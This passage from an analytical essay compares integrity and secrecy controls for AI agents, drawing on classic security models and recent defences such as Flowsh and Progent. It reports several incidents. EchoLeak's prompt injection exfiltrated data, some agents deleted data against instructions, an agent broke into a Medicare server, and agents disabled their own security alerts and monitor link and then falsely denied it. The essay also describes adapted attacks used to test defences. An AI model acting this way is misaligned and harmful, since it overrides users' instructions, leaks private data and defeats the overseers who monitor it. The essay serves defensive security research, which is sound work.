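or 4.3%. A model that misses 11% would reduce this to 0.55% if its mistakes were independent too. With a correlation of 0.26 the figure is 2.3%, and with a correlation of 0.5 it is 4.0%, hardly better than Dave. The model is probably still the better choice for routine checks, but its advantage could be much smaller than the test suggests.

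People seem to pay more attention when they review something substantial. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may just need more changes, and a rejection doesn't prove that the user found a danger, but the difference still supports asking people fewer, larger questions. L3M does this by consulting a person on reviewed actions only when the two models can't agree, and by showing them the action's effect instead of a command to decipher.

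Even a clear request may not give a person independent evidence. Eisenach and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reason can leave out where a value came from. If Dave sees only the agent's summary of an invoice, he may approve a payment because the summary repeats the attacker's claim. He would do better to check a new supplier's bank details by calling a number that didn't come from the invoice, just as Beth can still count the boxes in the storeroom herself.

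## Whether AI agents need integrity controls more than secrecy controls

Certified tools, separate duties and a second check on each payment all limit what an agent can change. They do less to limit what it can reveal. The argument for putting them first has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The main danger from AI agents is harmful action.
2. Harmful action is a failure of integrity.
3. Therefore controls that come from commerce suit agents better than controls that come from military secrecy.

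AI developers give the first premise only qualified support. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, says in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that consequential actions outside an agent's intended scope are "chief among" the new security challenges, but it calls access to private data "equally concerning".

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Public incidents are a more direct test. An incident counts as a disclosure if information reached someone not entitled to it, and as a wrongful change if an agent altered or destroyed data or settings without authority. Security specialists often class lost data as a failure of availability, but under Clark and Wilson's rules, deleting data counts as changing it.

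*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a disclosure flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. An attacker sent the user an email containing instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email and followed the instructions. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions missed the text, and its filter for removing outside links missed an unusual link format. Copilot then put private data into the address of an image that loaded automatically, so the user didn't have to click anything. The request got past a rule against contacting unknown websites because it went through an approved Microsoft Teams address that passed it on to the attacker.

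Researchers found this flaw, and nobody is known to have used it against a customer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) therefore records it as a demonstrated capability, not realised harm. The registry counts a July 2025 incident at Replit, a programming platform, as realised harm. A coding agent there reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

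*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists more deletions. A coding agent deleted data belonging to DataTalks.Club, an online community, because it acted on the wrong target. Another user told OpenClaw, a personal assistant, only to suggest emails to delete. The assistant later compressed its record of the conversation, lost that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails. The paper also lists coding agents that used employees' accounts to post internal screenshots to public repositories.

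The June 2026 breach of an Australian Medicare portal mostly disclosed information. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server. OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. The portal holds non-sensitive information, as Coker (2026) notes in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

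ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two incidents from October 2026. In one, an agent making a repair turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's link to a monitor so that the result would match a reference version, then told the user that it hadn't removed the link. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

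| Incident | Disclosure | Wrongful change |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes, in a demonstration | No |
| Replit database | No | Yes |
| DataTalks.Club data | No | Yes |
| OpenClaw emails | No | Yes |
| Internal screenshots | Yes | No |
| Medicare portal | Yes | Yes, a test file |
| Security alerts turned off | No | Yes |
| Monitor removed | No | Yes |
| False denial about the monitor | No | No |

The false denial belongs in neither column because it gave a person wrong information without changing any record. The catalogue lists six incidents of "fabrication", in which an agent stated false facts that someone relied on. Some of these may also have led to a wrong record.

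The catalogue's totals support the first premise. Data loss was the main harm in 32 (44%) of its 72 real-world cases, disclosure in 10 (14%) and escape from containment in another 10. Secrecy labels would not have protected the Replit database if the agent already had permission to write to it, because they don't restrict how an authorised program changes data. Under rule E1, the system would have blocked the deletion unless someone had certified a program to perform it.

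*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) opens with recent examples of successful deliberate attacks. Most are thefts or exposures of data, such as private code repositories, emails, chat records and passwords, though they also include intrusions into servers and bank accounts. Agents seem to delete things mainly by mistake, while attackers mainly want information. A firm that worries more about data theft than about agents' mistakes therefore has less reason to accept the first premise.

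### What these counts leave out

None of these figures shows how often agents cause each kind of harm. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) points out that the main databases of AI incidents consist of events reported in the news. They don't count agents that worked without incident, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. A deleted company database is also more newsworthy than an assistant that quietly showed one employee another's salary.

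*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared incidents with the word "agent" in their titles and found that even the databases differed in which ones they included. One database had 20 and another had 16, but only six appeared in both, or 20% of the 30 different incidents.

Ecologists use a similar overlap to estimate how many animals live in an area. If the two databases had sampled incidents independently, the total would be about

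(20 × 16) / 6 ≈ 53,

and the databases would have missed 23 of them. The real total is probably higher. Both databases depend on the news, so a widely reported incident is likely to enter both and an unreported one will enter neither.

Disclosures are also easier to miss than deletions. The owner of a deleted database finds out when the software stops working, but copying a file leaves the original in place. The Medicare portal's owner did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it almost two months later, in a review of billions of agent runs, and took another month to report it. The catalogue's ratio of about three data losses to each disclosure may therefore reflect how easily each is detected as much as how often agents cause it.

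### Harmful actions that leave the records correct

An agent can do harm while every record stays correct, which counts against the second premise, that harmful action is a failure of integrity. Suppose the firm's agent sends Ardley Tools a rude and baseless accusation of fraud. Ardley stops supplying the firm, but the ledger is still correct. Or suppose the agent is allowed to order packaging, and orders ten years' supply. The order, delivery, invoice and payment all match, and every record is accurate, but the firm has bought too much packaging.

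Physical actions raise the same problem. Metere (2026) warns in *enclawed* that connecting an agent to a robot, an electric door, a vehicle or an irrigation valve can turn a mistake in a chat into damage or injury. If the agent opens a storeroom door at midnight, an accurate log of the event will not prevent a theft.

The firm could treat the door's position as a constrained data item and certify an "open door" program that works only during business hours. Clark and Wilson's rules can cover this case fairly easily, and the 1987 workshop had already suggested using them for commands to military equipment. But someone has to foresee the harm and define valid states to exclude it. This is much harder for messages, because no list of valid sentences would exclude every harmful one.

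Bruce Schneier, a security expert who argues that integrity matters most for AI, uses the word more broadly. In *The Age of Integrity*, published on Schneier on Security in June 2025, he includes the correctness of data from collection to deletion, and he counts accidents as well as attacks. He also includes errors in an AI model's inputs, outputs and training, and he treats the undo button and the reboot as integrity measures. In this sense the excessive order and the baseless accusation are probably integrity failures too, since both come from incorrect processing.

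The broad meaning of "integrity" makes the second premise more plausible, but it weakens the step to the conclusion. Commercial controls protect records against unauthorised or malformed changes, but they don't guarantee that everything an AI model produces is correct. The argument relies on the broad sense to cover all harmful actions and on the narrow sense to show that Clark and Wilson's controls prevent them.

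Schneier's own position is easier to defend because he doesn't claim that nine rules from 1987 would be enough. He says that most attacks on AI systems are integrity attacks. He includes prompt injection because the model can't distinguish legitimate commands from malicious ones. He is classifying attacks by how they work, not by the harm they do. In this sense, EchoLeak was an integrity attack even though it caused a loss of secrecy. On this view, the firm needs integrity controls even if it cares only about protecting its secrets.

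He repeated the case at a conference in March 2026. SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports that he cited double-entry bookkeeping as a process with integrity, and said that correctness matters most once computers have "write access to the world". A car might otherwise calculate the wrong braking distance. He also said that no company should give AI its sensitive data without integrity. His remedies included checking sources, validating data, granting only the access a task needs, and separating content from commands. Granting less access also protects secrets, so his remedies do not serve integrity alone.

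### The case for putting secrecy first

Metere reached the opposite conclusion when designing enclawed, a hardened version of OpenClaw for organisations such as hospitals, banks and defence contractors. Enclawed takes its main rules from Bell and LaPadula. Metere decided against using Clark and Wilson's model as the main one, calling it "overengineered for chat-mediated AI" and objecting that it requires each application to define its own integrity checks.

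Metere gives five reasons for starting with secrecy:

- The regulations that these organisations must follow are mainly about confidentiality.
- Comparing two labels is a simple calculation, which makes the rules easier to verify.
- Hospitals, banks and governments already sort information into levels of sensitivity.
- The host enforces the labels, so users and add-on programs can't override them.
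- Integrity controls can be a separate layer, added later without changing the labels.

The objection about integrity checks is fair for an assistant that mostly answers questions. A hospital would struggle to write an integrity verification procedure (IVP) for a summary of a patient's notes, because the summary has no equation like the one for the ledger. If the assistant can't change the notes, leaking them is probably the worst thing it can do.

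Some of the other reasons are weaker. Looking up an access triple is as simple as comparing labels, and an operating system can make both mandatory. The difficult part of Clark and Wilson's model is certification. Label comparison has no equivalent step, because labels aren't meant to show that a change is correct. Also, not every regulation Metere cites is mainly about secrecy. NIST's SP 800-53, for example, also requires separation of duties and checks on input.

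The setting explains much of the disagreement. Metere assumes a single user with the organisation's highest clearance, models running locally, and no connection to the public internet. The isolation that protects secrets also prevents many harmful actions, such as paying an invented supplier or emailing a stranger. Even so, enclawed includes a way to undo an agent's actions, which Metere based on well-formed transactions, and lets a person pause the agent or approve its requests.

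### The hostile program in the military model

Bell and LaPadula's rules have another advantage for agents, which Metere does not mention. They don't depend on trusting the program, which is how they stopped Harry's text editor from leaking Tom's file. An agent that has read a planted instruction is much like that editor, because it has its user's permissions but somebody else is choosing what it does with them.

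Clark and Wilson assumed almost the reverse, since they relied on certified programs to constrain people they did not trust. Their model can still contain a hijacked agent by treating it as an untrustworthy clerk, but it has no rule about what a clerk may do with information after reading it. It would not stop a clerk whose job includes reading the price list from copying and selling it.

The text editor was hostile from the start, whereas an agent may work properly until it opens a malicious invoice. A label based on what the agent has read so far therefore suits it better than one fixed when the session starts.

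An agent with no saved notes also starts each new session without any memory of earlier ones. The military has to trust a person with a Secret clearance to keep secrets out of an unclassified memo, because the person still remembers them. The firm could have the agent read its price list in one session and write to suppliers in another, without relying on the agent's discretion. This fails if the agent keeps notes between sessions, unless the notes carry labels too.

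Labels protect the ledger much less than they protect secrets because, as Boebert and Kain pointed out, a hostile program with permission to change the ledger can enter a wrong figure. The firm can let an untrustworthy agent read secrets if nothing the agent writes can reach an outsider, but it still needs to make the agent use a certified tool to change the ledger.

### Sending data is an action

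A system can enforce both secrecy and integrity controls at the tool call. To reveal anything to an outsider, an agent has to send an email, post a file or request a web page, and a tool can refuse each of these actions. The screenshots became public because coding agents published them, and EchoLeak worked because a program loaded an image.

The Frontier Model Forum's advice on data theft relies on the fact that an attack like EchoLeak needs an agent that can see private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and one proposed defence is never to give an agent all three. A firm could stop the theft either by removing the private data, which is a secrecy control, or by restricting the agent's outgoing messages, which is a control on action.

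The two controls still check different things. Suppose the firm's "send email" tool accepts only approved suppliers as recipients. It will block an email of the price list to a stranger, but it will let the agent tell Ardley what Brook Packaging charges, because Ardley is an approved supplier. A label restricting Brook's prices to the firm's staff would stop that message. The label would not stop the agent from cancelling Ardley's order by mistake, since Ardley is entitled to know about its own order.

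### Two policies in one shell

Some recent systems label everything an agent reads for both integrity and secrecy. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2025, did this for tools with predictable effects, such as one that sends email. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to the shell, whose commands can do almost anything.

Flowsh marks data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read them. When a command combines several sources, the result is untrusted if any source was, and only people entitled to read every source may read the result. If Alan, Beth and Carol may read one file and Beth, Carol and Dave may read another, then

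{Alan, Beth, Carol} ∩ {Beth, Carol, Dave} = {Beth, Carol},

so only Beth and Carol may read a summary of both.

Two policies use these labels:

- Integrity: the agent may take an action only if its decision and the details of the action depend entirely on trusted sources.
- Confidentiality: the agent may send data only to recipients who are all entitled to read them.

Flowsh applies the integrity policy to protected files, such as those that run automatically when a user logs in. For a message to the outside, it is enough to satisfy either policy. Suppose the firm's agent may read a price list, which is trusted but only for staff, and a supplier's web page, which is public but untrusted:

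| What the agent has read | Send data to an outside website | Change a protected file |
|---|---|---|
| Price list only | Allowed | Allowed |
| Web page only | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Both | Needs approval | Needs approval |

In the top row, the agent can send the staff's price list to an outsider. Flowsh allows this because no untrusted text could have prompted it, so the user presumably wanted it. This rule protects against planted instructions but not against the agent's own errors. Kim and colleagues say users can remove this exception if they accept more requests for approval.

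Flowsh watches what a command does instead of predicting it. It records which files and websites the command reads, holds changes to files in a temporary layer, and checks the labels before anything takes effect. Cordon holds changes in a similar way. Flowsh can't take back a message, so it checks each one before sending it. Even a request to read a web page counts as sending data, because the address can contain a secret. OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web wrote to a public wiki and exchanged messages there.

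Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office tasks and on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, three times each. They compared it with an open sandbox, which restricts nothing. In one set of tests, each system had to ask for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe:

| Tasks | System | Completed | Requests per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Open sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 |
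| Office | Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | Open sandbox | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | Flowsh | 67.8% | 0.4 |

The researchers testing Flowsh planted attack text in emails, web pages and other sources. They assumed that once the model had received this text, the attacker controlled everything the model produced, which is the strongest form of the military's assumption about programs. With nobody available to approve requests, all 51 attacks succeeded in the open sandbox and none of 40 succeeded against Flowsh. A conventional sandbox with fixed lists of permitted files and websites let through 3 of 39 attacks.

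This is good evidence that labels can stop a completely hijacked agent, at least from carrying out the thefts and file changes that the policies covered. But the labels also considerably reduced how much work the agent could finish. Without approvals, Flowsh completed only 58.8% of the office tasks. It finished all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Where the data were also private, it finished 6 of 27.

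The approver in the other tests was a program that never made a mistake. Human testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Flowsh might help people do better, since its first request was about the attack in 39 of 45 attack runs. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether people or AI reviewers make better decisions with the information Flowsh provides.

Flowsh's integrity policy also wouldn't stop most of the deletions in the catalogue. If a coding agent has read only trusted files and decides to delete one, the deletion satisfies the policy, because the labels track where a decision came from and not whether the resulting change is correct.

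### Whether current defences follow Biba or Clark and Wilson

Biba's rules had the same limitation. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) interprets several current defences as versions of Biba's model. On this reading, an agent that reads untrusted text drops to a lower integrity level, as under the low-water-mark policy. It can then no longer authorise an important action, which needs approval through a trusted channel.

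The "pay invoice" problem also applies to AI agents. Every invoice comes from outside, so Flowsh's integrity policy would require approval for any payment whose amount came from one. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an agent that must read an email and add any meeting it proposes to a calendar. The agent can't do this unless untrusted text influences its action. Designers usually respond by asking the user to approve the action, which is the modern form of Biba's exempt security officer. Clark and Wilson would instead have someone certify a calendar tool that accepts a date from any source and can use it only to add a meeting.

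Other designs, such as *Mnemosyne* (2026), are closer to that approach. A language model proposes a change, and a separate gate checks it against declared rules before adding it to a permanent log. The rules can require steps to happen in a certain order, which Clark and Wilson had to leave to individual programs. If somebody has declared the right rules, the guarantees hold no matter who made the proposal, so they cover an agent's own mistakes as well as planted instructions.

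Progent, one of the systems that Narisetty and colleagues classify, also looks more like Clark and Wilson's model than Biba's. It checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments, roughly as an access triple does, but it doesn't track where the arguments came from. So the resemblance to Biba is strong for FIDES and Flowsh but doesn't extend to the whole field.

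Narisetty and colleagues were more concerned about how researchers had tested these systems. Most results came from fixed sets of attacks written before the defence existed. Earlier defences, which trained models to resist planted instructions or tried to detect them, had also done well on fixed tests. When other researchers designed attacks specifically for twelve of those defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

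They therefore attacked Progent with its design in mind. Progent uses a language model to write its rules and to update them as the agent works. The new attack described the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, in the hope that this model would permit it. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and worked on tasks from AgentDojo in banking, the chat service Slack and general office work. The figures are averages of three runs:

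| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking attacks that succeeded | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack attacks that succeeded | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office attacks that succeeded | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent resisted the attacks, but the test was not hard. The adapted attack may have done worse than the standard one because its polite wording was less likely to persuade the agent, with or without Progent. The office results can't be used to judge Progent, since the small model ignored the attacker's instructions even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one style of attack and did not test whether an attacker could succeed using actions that Progent already allowed, like the payment to Brook. Progent also made about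 15 times as many model calls per task, and the agent completed far fewer tasks.

The attack on Progent targeted the part that departs most from Clark and Wilson's rules. Their rule E4 lets only a certifier change the list of permissions. In the tested configuration, a language model could add permissions while the agent was working, based partly on results that an attacker might have written. Progent can also run in a mode where updates only narrow the agent's permissions. An attacker who deceived the model could then block the agent's work but not give it new permissions.
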